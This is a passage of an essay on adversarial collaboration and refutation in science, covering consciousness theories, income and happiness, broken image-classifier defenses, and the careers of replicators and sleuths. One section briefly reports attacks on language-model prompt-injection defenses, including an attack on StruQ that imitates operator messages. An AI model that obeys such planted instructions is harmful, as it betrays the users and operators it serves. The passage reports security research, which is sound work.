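In the 2023 preprint of the study, proponents of integrated information theory read the results as support for their claims about where consciousness arises and how long the related brain activity lasts. They attributed the failure of their synchrony prediction to a shortage of electrodes in early visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that this shortage could explain the failure, but they still urge the theory's proponents to test the prediction again and to work out what follows if it fails.

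Some of this may get a better test in animals, where researchers can record from single neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their co-authors include Tononi and Christof Koch, another proponent of Tononi's theory.

### The charge of pseudoscience

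The team first presented its results in New York in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage had presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, although the experiment had tested only predictions with little connection to its core. They also found its implications hard to believe. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time for Integrated Information* gives the example of a grid of connected logic gates, which the theory would count as conscious even when the gates were inactive.

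Some critics think that experiments can never test the theory's core, because of an older objection by Adrien Doerig and colleagues called the "unfolding argument". Engineers can replace a network that has feedback loops with a larger one that has none but gives the same output for every input. According to the theory, the first network may be conscious and the second is not. Yet the two would behave identically, even when answering questions about their experiences, so no behavioural test could show that the theory is right about either.

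Tononi and colleagues replied in 2025 that their theory makes testable predictions, and that the critics were really defending a rival assumption, that consciousness is a kind of computation. In the Nautilus essay *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that he and Àlex Gómez-Marín considered the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted but also found fault with the theory's defence. Ruan and Li also reject the label in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (2024), though they think the theory invites such criticism by leaning towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world.

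The Cogitate results partly support both sides. The theory's proponents committed to a prediction about synchrony and it failed publicly, which is evidence against the charge that they avoid tests. But they can give up that prediction and keep phi, so the critics were right that the experiment did not test the core of the theory.

### Money and happiness

Rivals can sometimes find the source of their disagreement without a new experiment, as Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) did in *Income and emotional well-being* using data that one of them already had.

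In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had often smiled. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond that income. He had prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, usually several times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

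Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that both findings were valid and asked Mellers to facilitate. They suspected that the plateau existed only among unhappy people and that an overall average would hide it. To check, they ranked the people in each income group of Killingsworth's data by happiness and compared the same ranks across groups. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, a scale on which every doubling of income is an equal step.

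| Rank, from least happy | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15% or so of people, happiness almost stops rising once income reaches about $100,000, much as Kahneman and Deaton had reported for everyone. Among happier people, it keeps rising with income.

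Kahneman and Deaton missed this because of the Gallup questions. A contented person and a delighted one may both answer yes to every question about good feelings and get the top score, which leaves no room to record any further gain. At high incomes the average score for good feelings was already 89% of the maximum, so the survey could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Killingsworth had a better scale but looked only at averages, in which an unusually steep rise among the happiest offset the plateau among the least happy.

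None of the three had predicted that steep rise, and the evidence for it is weaker (p = .023). All of these effects are small. Median happiness is only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. According to the paper, Deaton took no part and should not be taken to endorse its conclusions.

This dispute was easier to resolve than the one about consciousness because Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that they were measuring the same thing and that Killingsworth's scale was better. Theories of consciousness, as Seth writes in Nautilus, often start from different assumptions and try to explain different things.

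### What participants say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects answered. Most found the collaboration harder than their usual work, largely because the two sides had to argue over every definition and method. But they seldom reported open conflict, and it was usually minor. Nobody thought the resulting paper was worse than their other work, and 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only with the right partner or question.

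Changes of mind were less common. About a third of the participants said that someone had changed their view, a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None reported that the results favoured the other side more than their own. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

Isch and colleagues heard from arbiters whose methods may help explain why there was so little conflict. The arbiters described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate e-mail threads. One analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, so that she couldn't favour either side.

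The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who answered came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and none came from abandoned ones. Participants were also assessing their own work, and most researchers would find it awkward to call their own paper poor. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark co-founded an organisation that promotes adversarial collaboration, and both had worked on at least one of the projects on the list. Their finding about changes of mind is more convincing because it doesn't make the method look good.

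Kahneman thought a collaboration could be worthwhile even if the rivals didn't change their minds. Seth recalls his argument that other researchers can read the results and change theirs.

### AI as an organiser

Preparing a collaboration takes so much work that Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried giving part of it to AI. Their June 2026 paper, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describes a dispute about how people estimate the make-up of a crowd. People who see a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the group is also a minority where they live.

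Language models extracted the claims from the two camps' arguments, organised them, identified the main points of disagreement and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposals into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People did overestimate the minority's share, and they overestimated it by more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses became more similar.

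Mellers and colleagues did not compare this project with a collaboration run without AI, or with any other way of settling a dispute. The camps might have agreed just as well with a human organiser, and it isn't clear how much time the models saved. The models may also have helped by seeming impartial, but the researchers didn't test that separately.

### Fraud and unwilling rivals

Adversarial collaborators look for the source of a disagreement, but they do not usually consider fraud. Kahneman and Killingsworth started by agreeing that both of their studies were valid, and Killingsworth analysed his own data. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with the data. But if someone had altered a data file before such a collaboration began, the rivals could spend months working out a shared explanation for a pattern that had never existed. The procedure does not require anyone to compare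 versions of a file, as the forensic firm did for Harvard.

New data from neutral laboratories offer more protection, because a proponent who never handles the data can't change them, but few disputes attract enough money or patience to collect data this way. The Cogitate team has also released its data for others to check.

The rivals also have to agree to take part. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theory are the least likely to agree, and suggest recruiting less committed colleagues in their place. Someone accused of misconduct has even less reason to cooperate with the accuser. In machine learning, attackers and defenders sometimes work together, but an attacker doesn't need the defender's cooperation. Carlini, for example, could break AmI without first agreeing on a test with its designers.

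## Attackers and defenders in two disputed defenses

A successful attack doesn't always end the argument. In 2024 Carlini took part in two disputes over image defenses. The designers of one defense, Sabre, answered his attacks by changing the code. In the other dispute, Carlini and his colleagues made a mistake, and one of the defenders found it.

### An impossible accuracy

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters and reconstructs each picture before the classifier labels it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting. In one graph, the paper reported accuracy above 60% on the MNIST digits even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

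Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explained why no classifier can do this:

1. Every pixel has a value between 0 and 1, so it is never more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale.
2. The attacker may therefore set every pixel to 0.5. Whatever digit the picture showed, it is now a plain grey square.
3. The classifier receives the same grey square every time. If it always answers "7", it is right only for the sevens. If it guesses at random, it does no better on average.

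MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so robust accuracy at this limit can't be higher than about 10%, and a stronger attack might push it lower. Carlini's attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), gives Sabre's claimed accuracy at the same limit as 92.66%, even further above the 10% maximum.

On one test, the Sabre paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras attributed the increase to their filter, which they said removes noise from the pictures and makes them easier to label. But an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. If accuracy rose under attack, the attack did less damage than leaving the pictures unchanged would have.

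The year before, S&P had accepted a paper with an even stranger claim. According to Carlini, it reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on the same scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1 can replace any picture with any other.

### Changing one line at a time

The impossible figures proved that Sabre's tests were faulty, though not that Sabre was weak. To find out, Carlini read the test code.

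Diallo and Patras had used the shortcut that Athalye's team invented for steps without usable gradients, such as rounding. With this shortcut, the attack ignores the defense when calculating gradients. But Sabre's filter did have usable gradients. Carlini changed one line so that the attack used them, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first release of the code was incomplete, and they posted a new version with a rounding step that the paper didn't describe. The code chose how coarsely to round from the size of the attacker's limit. At 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, it rounded to zero decimal places, which makes each pixel either black or white. Rounding calls for the shortcut, but this time the test code left it out. Carlini added the shortcut, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

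The designers then said this version also needed another change before it would work on CIFAR-10. Carlini sent six e-mails over six weeks asking for the code, a description of the change, or its location in the paper. He also asked the conference's program chairs for help. He did not get the information, so he published his account on May 6, two weeks before the conference.

In late May the designers sent him new code, with changes to about 300 lines that the paper again didn't mention. He disabled one line during the attack and broke the defense a third time. The final version of the attack paper, which he posted that July, describes a fourth break.

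*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* includes the reply from Sabre's designers, who considered the missing steps too minor to be part of the basic method and said that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepted that released code may have bugs, especially after it has been tidied up for release. But he argued that if Sabre needs the rounding to withstand an attack, the rounding is part of the defense and the Sabre paper should have described it.

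An incomplete release might explain why the first attack worked so easily, but not the figures in the paper, which no version of Sabre could have achieved. The later versions also failed, so the bugs were probably not hiding a sound defense. Still, nearly all the public evidence about the exchange comes from Carlini. Six weeks is a short time to repair and retest a defense, and the designers may have had reasons for the delay that he didn't know about.

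### A defense built on many opinions

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, then at Google DeepMind, observed that when an attack makes a classifier call a dog a car, the classifier's inner layers often still respond as they would to a dog. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), they therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the small classifiers' answers.

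They also gave the model each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour. The inspiration was the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene in low resolution.

If a program simply averages the layers' scores, a single badly fooled layer can outweigh the rest. The designers replaced the average with a rule they call CrossMax. Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog:

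| Layer | Score for "dog" | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C (fooled) | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 1.7 for "dog" and 4 for "car", so averaging picks "car", as the attacker intended. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score from both of its scores. That leaves 0 and −2 for layer A, 0 and −1 for B, and −10 and 0 for C. It then makes a similar adjustment for each label, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes the second-highest score for each label, 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", and picks "dog". (The released code uses more layers and takes the third-highest score.) The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid can't set the price.

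Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with AutoAttack, a standard set of ready-made attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories. These figures were close to or above the best published results, even though the model had no adversarial training. When they attacked the model to make it classify an image as a different kind of object, the changes to the image looked like that object rather than random noise. Researchers had seen the same thing in models that really were robust.

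### Twenty rounds of eight

In November 2024 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported that the defense had almost no robustness. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained their own copies with the released code, because the designers had not published their largest models. They then strengthened the attack in stages, testing each on 100 pictures:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
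|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A standard gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further refinement on the real defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated restarts of the refinement | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The largest early gain came from removing CrossMax while preparing the attack. With CrossMax, each label's score depends on a single layer, and the choice of layer keeps changing as the attacker alters the picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had wanted this effect, and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. But it also masks the gradient, which kept AutoAttack from searching effectively.

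Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original attack was strong enough to test this model. They retrained the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a close neighbour with a different label. The attack found such a neighbour only 60% of the time.

Fort tried to reproduce the new attack with his own code, which tracked how much each picture had changed, and got inconsistent results. He then read the attackers' code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes what had gone wrong:

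1. In the first round, the attack changed each pixel by at most 8, as the rules allowed.
2. In the second round, it should have measured the limit from the original picture. It measured from the already altered picture instead, so a pixel could now be 16 away from where it had started.
3. The error grew in the same way with every round, and the default setting was 20 rounds.

If $x_0$ is a pixel's original value and $x_n$ its value after round $n$, the code guaranteed only that

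$$|x_n-x_0|\le|x_n-x_{n-1}|+\dots+|x_1-x_0|\le 8n,$$

which allows a change of 160 after 20 rounds. Fort measured largest changes of about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after rounds two, three and four. One of the altered pictures in his note has a change of about 83, and anyone can see the damage.

Jie Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis in an e-mail on December 10, 2024. Two days later Tramèr publicly apologised for "an unfortunate mistake". Fort published his note on January 22, 2025.

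In February the attackers, joined by a second team, issued a corrected report. Within the proper limit, their attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. In the report they thank Fort and call the defense's robustness "overclaimed" instead of saying the defense is not robust. Zhang and colleagues also advise researchers to check the size of the changes with a script separate from the attack code.

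### How much robustness was left

The corrected figures confirm the attackers' main criticism that AutoAttack greatly overstated the defense's strength. Fort traced the error to the repeated rounds, so the earlier stages were probably within the limit, and aiming at the averaged copy had already cut accuracy by about half. The new defense kept 11% accuracy, compared with 47% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, which Athalye's team tested in 2018.

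Fort was right that the defense still has some effect. Guessing on CIFAR-100 would be right 1% of the time, and an ordinary model under this kind of attack usually gets almost everything wrong. An accuracy of 14% is therefore a real but modest improvement, and it is far above 0.3%.

Fort also objected that the attackers had tested a weaker model based on a quick public demonstration. He measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers, under attacks that stayed within the limit. He called this figure preliminary, and he was testing his own defense. He gave no new result close to the original 48%.

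Fort also disputes researchers' usual assumption that a change within the limit of 8 out of 255 never alters what a picture shows to a person. At a lecture in November 2024, he presented two pictures that had fooled his model within that limit, a house that it labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of labels and mostly made the same mistakes. He argues that if people also see a road, the test shouldn't count the model's answer as a failure. Two pictures are enough to show that this can happen but not how often, and a short list of labels makes it easier for people to agree with the model.

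Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to people. The attackers concluded that such changes were poor evidence of robustness, because attacks on the pair's own model produced them, yet a better attack removed most of its accuracy.

This dispute was easier to resolve than the one over Sabre because both sides accepted the limit of 8 and, once Fort had the code, anyone could measure whether the attack stayed within it. Carlini was trying to test Sabre before its designers had decided what was in it, or at least before they had told him.

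### Why they seldom design a test together

Neither dispute began with a test both sides had agreed on. A designer has a reason to avoid such a test, because helping to break a new defense leaves the designer with little to publish. The rival theorists in the consciousness project, by contrast, could publish their joint results whichever theory did badly.

Attackers gain little by asking permission. They can start as soon as the designers release their code, and negotiating would let the designers delay or refuse. If the code is missing, attackers may need the designers' help, as Carlini did with Sabre, but then they depend on people who would probably prefer them to fail.

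The two groups also earn credit separately, defenders for publishing new methods and attackers for publishing papers that defeat them. *ACEA* (2026), which proposes a shared arena for testing language models, describes the two lines of research as advancing "largely in parallel". A joint paper reporting that a new defense doesn't work would probably help its designers' careers less than a paper presenting a successful defense, and the attackers could have reported the failure alone.

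Attackers and defenders would have trouble agreeing on a test even if they wanted to collaborate. A theory of consciousness may predict that a particular brain region will respond at a particular moment, and rivals can write that prediction down in advance. But the designer of a defense claims that no permitted change to an input will fool the model. If the two sides agree on ten attacks, the designer can adjust the defense to withstand those ten, and the result shows little about how it would handle others.

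An attacker also learns what to try from failed attempts. Zhang's team, for instance, added restarts because the attack still failed on some pictures after refinement. A fixed plan would have stopped them from responding to what they found, which is the purpose of an adaptive attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, tell designers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time the best attack requires.

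A fixed list of attacks would be even less useful for language models. According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting* (2025), an attacker can try so many kinds of text that people increasingly improvise the attacks, and designers therefore can't search for strong adaptive attacks automatically.

### Where they do cooperate

Attackers often contact defenders once they have a result. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of the defenses before submitting their paper, and nearly all the designers accepted the attacks. The designers had no part in planning the tests, but they had a chance to find the kind of error that Fort later found. The attackers also wrote that some of the techniques might still improve robustness, though a stronger test would be needed to support that claim.

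Contact before publication can improve the defense paper too. When Carlini partly broke the honeypot defense in 2020, Shan's team amended the defense in their conference paper, so readers could find out about the change. Sabre's designers changed their code after the conference accepted the paper. Carlini says he has also broken about a dozen unpublished defenses, so some of these exchanges may never become public.

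Attackers and defenders wrote the 2019 guidance together. Aleksander Madry and Dimitris Tsipras had helped develop adversarial training, the defense that survived Carlini's attacks. Nicolas Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, an earlier defense that Carlini and David Wagner broke in 2016. The group produced a checklist of common mistakes and put it in a public repository where others could suggest changes.

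One item requires designers to confirm that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker may make very large changes. Five years later, that check would have exposed the problem with Sabre's graph. Another requires attackers to stay within the limits that the defense is claimed to withstand. An attack that exceeds those limits may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues say that it is not a break. The November 2024 attack accidentally violated this rule, which Carlini had helped to write.

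The guidance also recommends that designers release the exact model they tested, with a simple way to run it. When Athalye's team attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them.

More recently, some designers have helped to break their own defenses. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve language model defenses in 2025, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. One of them, Sander Schulhoff, had described Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. He then helped to organise the contest in which people found 178 successful attacks on it. Another, Chawin Sitawarin, had co-designed StruQ, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions. The team reports that its attack on StruQ, which imitated messages from the system's operator, worked in every case it tried.

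Schulhoff and Sitawarin had already published these defenses, so they no longer risked losing a paper. Their participation shows that designers will help attackers when they have less to lose, but not that they would help before publication.

Researchers also switch between attacking and defending. David Wagner attacked defenses with Carlini in 2017 and 2018, then helped design StruQ and MetaSecAlign, both of which Carlini's team broke in 2025. That same year, Carlini and Tramèr co-designed a defense against prompt injection. Researchers who have done both probably find it easier to accept a successful attack on their own work.

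*ACEA*, from September 2026, would test attacks and defenses against each other more directly, by running an attacking program and a defending program on the same language model. Users could then see how a particular attacker does against a particular defender, without the problem of tests run on different models. But the comparison would cover only the programs that people enter, and a defender that beats all of those attackers may still lose to one that was not entered.

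### What a joint test could borrow

Attackers and defenders could adopt the parts of adversarial collaboration that define the claim, while leaving attackers free to choose their attacks. Before the attack, the defenders would hand over a complete, numbered version of the code and the trained model. They could repair the defense afterwards, but the repaired version would count as a new defense with its own description. Under this rule, Carlini would not have had to ask what Sabre contained, and Fort's opponents would have attacked the model he considered strongest.

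The two sides could also agree on the pictures, the permitted changes to them and what the scores mean. Fort regards 14% or 20% as meaningful robustness, while the attackers compare such figures with the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan claimed. They could have decided before the test whether the defense had to match its published accuracy, beat adversarial training or only do better than an undefended model.

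A neutral group could then check the result, much as independent laboratories collected the data on consciousness, but at far lower cost than a brain-scanning study. The group would need the original pictures, the altered ones and the agreed model. A short program could measure the change to each picture, discard any picture that exceeded the limit and run the rest through the model. This check would have caught the error in the November 2024 attack before publication.

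Publishing the attack and the reply together, as the Institute for Replication does, would let readers judge both accounts at once. Both sides would need a deadline, so that neither could delay publication by not answering.

The attacker should remain free to choose her methods and change them as she learns, though the two sides can agree on a time limit. If the defense survives, they could jointly report only that a capable team with full access and the designers' help tried to break it and failed.

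## Rewards and penalties for publishing a refutation

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner won a best paper award at ICML 2018 for their study defeating the masked-gradient defenses from ICLR. Carlini (2018) recalls in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that the award came with a second talk, which he used to advise designers on testing their own work. Data Colada's three bloggers faced a $25 million lawsuit over their best-known investigation.

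### Prizes for attacks

Carlini and Wagner had already won a best student paper award at the 2017 IEEE security conference for the paper that broke defensive distillation. That paper also introduced an attack that other researchers used for years. The later prize-winning paper, besides breaking defenses, explained why a whole family of defenses looked stronger than it was.

In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Carlini says that he usually isn't doing new science when he attacks an image defense. He goes through the faults he has seen before until he finds one that fits. He estimates that breaking the Sabre defense took an hour or two of work.

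His success is a poor guide to how the field treats attackers in general. In the same interview he says that the papers he co-wrote had probably broken more defenses for image classifiers than all other papers combined. He thinks this is mostly because he enjoys the work and gets to new defenses first. But if breaking defenses were a reliable way to advance a career, more people would presumably compete with him. His prizes and his jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic show that a prolific attacker can do very well, but a doctoral student who breaks one defense with a known method may struggle to publish the result.

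### Publishing a refutation in other fields

Some critics in other fields also benefited, though few could have counted on doing so. While still a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon published a journal article critiquing the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet and appeared on *The Colbert Report*. Sholto David received $2.6 million from the Dana-Farber settlement, but most sleuths' findings never lead to a settlement. Data Colada's supporters donated more than $300,000 towards the bloggers' legal defence.

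Abel Brodeur had trouble getting money for replication. When he applied to traditional funders, Klemin reports, the Institute for Replication scored zero for novelty, which was enough to get the application rejected. The Institute now has private funding and offers participants in its games co-authorship of the papers that combine their results.

A survey by the journal *Nature* suggests that most failed replications stay unpublished. *1,500 scientists lift the lid on reproducibility* (Monya Baker, 2016) reports that more than 70% of the 1,576 respondents had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Only 13% had published a failed replication, while 24% had published a successful one. Some who published a failure said that editors and reviewers had made them play down the comparison with the original study. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages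 may not hold for scientists in general.

Publication doesn't guarantee attention either. *Is economics self-correcting?*, by Jörg Ankel-Peters, Nathan Fiala and Florian Neubauer, found that other researchers barely cited replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. An economist who publishes such a comment still gains a publication in one of the field's best journals, but a new finding there would probably do more for her career.

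### Threats against sleuths

Elisabeth Bik has received both threats and prizes. In 2021 the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, whose papers she had questioned, filed a criminal complaint accusing her of harassment and attempted extortion. She rejected the accusations, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter supporting her. In 2024 she won a €200,000 award from the Einstein Foundation Berlin and put the money into a fund for other sleuths. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the parent organisation of Retraction Watch, lists the fund and a residency programme for sleuths among its projects.

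Whistleblowers inside a laboratory seldom get public support of this kind. James Heathers, who co-developed the GRIM test, has talked to about 50 of them. He describes them in *Introducing the medical evidence*, a post on his blog jamesclaims, as isolated, afraid of reprisals and unsure how to write up a complaint, and two cried on the phone. This is one man's impression, and whistleblowers whose employers listened would have had little reason to call him.

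### "Methodological terrorism"

In September 2016 a draft column by Susan Fiske, a psychologist at Princeton and a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, circulated online. She accused some critics of "methodological terrorism" for attacking researchers on blogs and social media. She objected that anyone could post an accusation online without going through an editor, who can filter out personal attacks and give the original researcher a chance to reply. She also wrote that the hostility was driving people out of the field, especially students and junior researchers. The published column made the same argument without the phrase "methodological terrorism".

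Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who often criticises psychology papers on his blog, replied that journals had given critics little choice, because they published criticism slowly or not at all while the original claims kept attracting press coverage and citations. He thought anyone who publishes a claim should expect others to discuss it in public.

Fiske deliberately named nobody, so readers couldn't check whether the critics she had in mind had attacked people or only their papers. One much-discussed fight was over a 2014 special issue of replications in the journal *Social Psychology*. A single failed replication led to accusations and name-calling on social media, an episode people called "repligate". Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, point out that the other 14 articles, most of which also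 included failures to replicate, led only to ordinary scientific debate. Brian Nosek co-edited the special issue, so he isn't a neutral witness, but anyone can read the exchanges.

The quarrel over "power posing" supports some of what each side said. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who stood in expansive poses had different hormone levels afterwards and took more risks. A larger study didn't find those effects, and Data Colada and Gelman criticised the evidence in public. In 2016 Carney posted a statement that she no longer believed the effect was real, and many psychologists praised her. Cuddy kept defending the claim that the poses make people feel more powerful. She received a lot of personal abuse, and in 2017 she left her tenure-track job at Harvard Business School. The critics had a sound scientific case, but Cuddy was treated much as Fiske had described.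 She was also far more famous than Carney, thanks to a TED talk, so their different responses to the criticism may explain only part of the difference in how people treated them.

### "Research parasites"

A similar dispute began in medicine in January 2016, when Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen wrote an editorial on data sharing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that some clinical researchers feared "research parasites", who would use other people's data for their own ends and might even try to disprove the original team's conclusions.

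The editorial raised two main concerns. Someone who didn't help run a trial may misunderstand how its data were produced and, for example, combine groups of patients who aren't comparable. The people who ran it may have spent years recruiting patients, expecting to write several papers, and an outsider could publish those papers first. Longo and Drazen wanted outsiders to approach the original team with a new idea and collaborate as co-authors.

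Many scientists answered that trying to disprove a conclusion is a normal part of research. If outsiders could use data only as co-authors with the original team, that team could choose who checked its work. Drazen soon wrote that the journal was committed to data sharing. Casey Greene, a computational biologist, helped turn the insult into an annual Research Parasite Award for good use of other people's data.

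Authors reasonably fear losing papers to outsiders, but a journal can address this by letting them keep their data to themselves for a fixed period. Authors who comment on a reanalysis can often clear up misunderstandings, as most replicators at the Institute for Replication found. Neither concern justifies a veto. If Reinhart and Rogoff had shared their spreadsheet only with prospective co-authors, Herndon might never have found the short formula.

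### How people judge a failed replication

Authors usually fear that a failed replication will ruin their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether that fear is realistic. They recruited 281 published scientists, mostly through psychology networks, and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an independent laboratory failed twice to replicate a finding, then published and blogged about the failure. The finding was either the participant's own or another scientist's. The original scientist then wrote online either "it looks like I was wrong" or that the effect still seemed real.

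Participants answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage to the scientist's reputation. On average, they expected more damage if the failed finding was their own (2.87) than if it was another scientist's (2.24). They expected less damage for other scientists who admitted the error (2.09) than for those who didn't (2.38).

Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm, but they asked the two groups different questions. People who imagined their own failure predicted what "other scientists would" think, while the rest reported what "I would" think. Most people probably consider themselves fairer than their colleagues, so some of the gap may come from flattering self-reports instead of exaggerated fear. This objection doesn't apply to the benefit of admitting an error, because both groups in that comparison answered for themselves.

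Ebersole and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 4,786 American adults. Respondents read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and rated X's ability and ethics. They rated X again after reading each of several versions of what happened next. The table gives the change from the first rating in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. A change of 0.27 is roughly half a point on the 13-point scale.

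| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

X's ratings fell slightly to moderately when someone else failed to replicate the result, and fell most if X criticised the replication. They rose if X agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the results differed. Smaller samples of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, although the researchers were more forgiving when X simply moved on.

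*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022), a study of whether a researcher's gender affects these judgements, is less reassuring about the same research and suggests that the fear of a failed replication may be well-founded. Both readings fit the data, because a failed replication alone does the author some harm, which the author's response can undo.

But the respondents knew nothing else about X and had no job or grant to award. When the psychologists compared a scientist with "boring but certain" results to one with "exciting but uncertain" results, they considered the first better and more ethical but thought the second was more likely to get and keep a job. So a researcher could win her colleagues' respect for a correction and still lose a post to someone with more striking results. Ebersole and colleagues left the replicators' reputation for later research.

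### After a retraction

Citations show how scientists treat a real colleague's work, rather than what they say about a hypothetical colleague. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared 376 biomedical researchers at US institutions who had a retracted paper with 759 who did not. After a retraction, citations to the researcher's earlier papers that were still in good standing fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Readers apparently inferred that the rest of the work was less reliable than they had believed.

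When the team separated misconduct from honest mistakes, it found that eminent scientists lost proportionally more citations than less prominent ones after misconduct, but it found no such difference after honest mistakes. This doesn't mean that honest mistakes had no effect on citations, because the finding only compares the two groups of scientists.

*The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the harm an honest mistake does to its author. Across many fields, citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% per year after a retraction, but they showed no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves. Self-reporting may partly explain the difference, but authors are also more likely to report innocent errors than fraud, and colleagues might have forgiven innocent errors anyway.

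Some losses don't show up in citation counts. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2025), Shahan Ali Memon, Kinga Makovi and Bedoor AlShebli found that authors often stopped publishing around the time of a retraction, especially if they had little experience or the case attracted a lot of attention. Ciacci, whom nobody accused of misconduct, says he missed a promotion because of his retraction.

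In 2026 the Center for Scientific Integrity began giving a $2,500 prize, the Ctrl-Z Award, to people who correct their own work. Alyssa Smith was finishing her doctorate and applying for jobs when she found a small mathematical mistake in her paper about social media. While fixing it, she found a much worse error in the code that had collected the data. A new analysis supported her original conclusions, but so much had changed that she had to retract the paper. Smith, who is now an assistant professor, told the Center that her first instinct was to let as few people as possible know.

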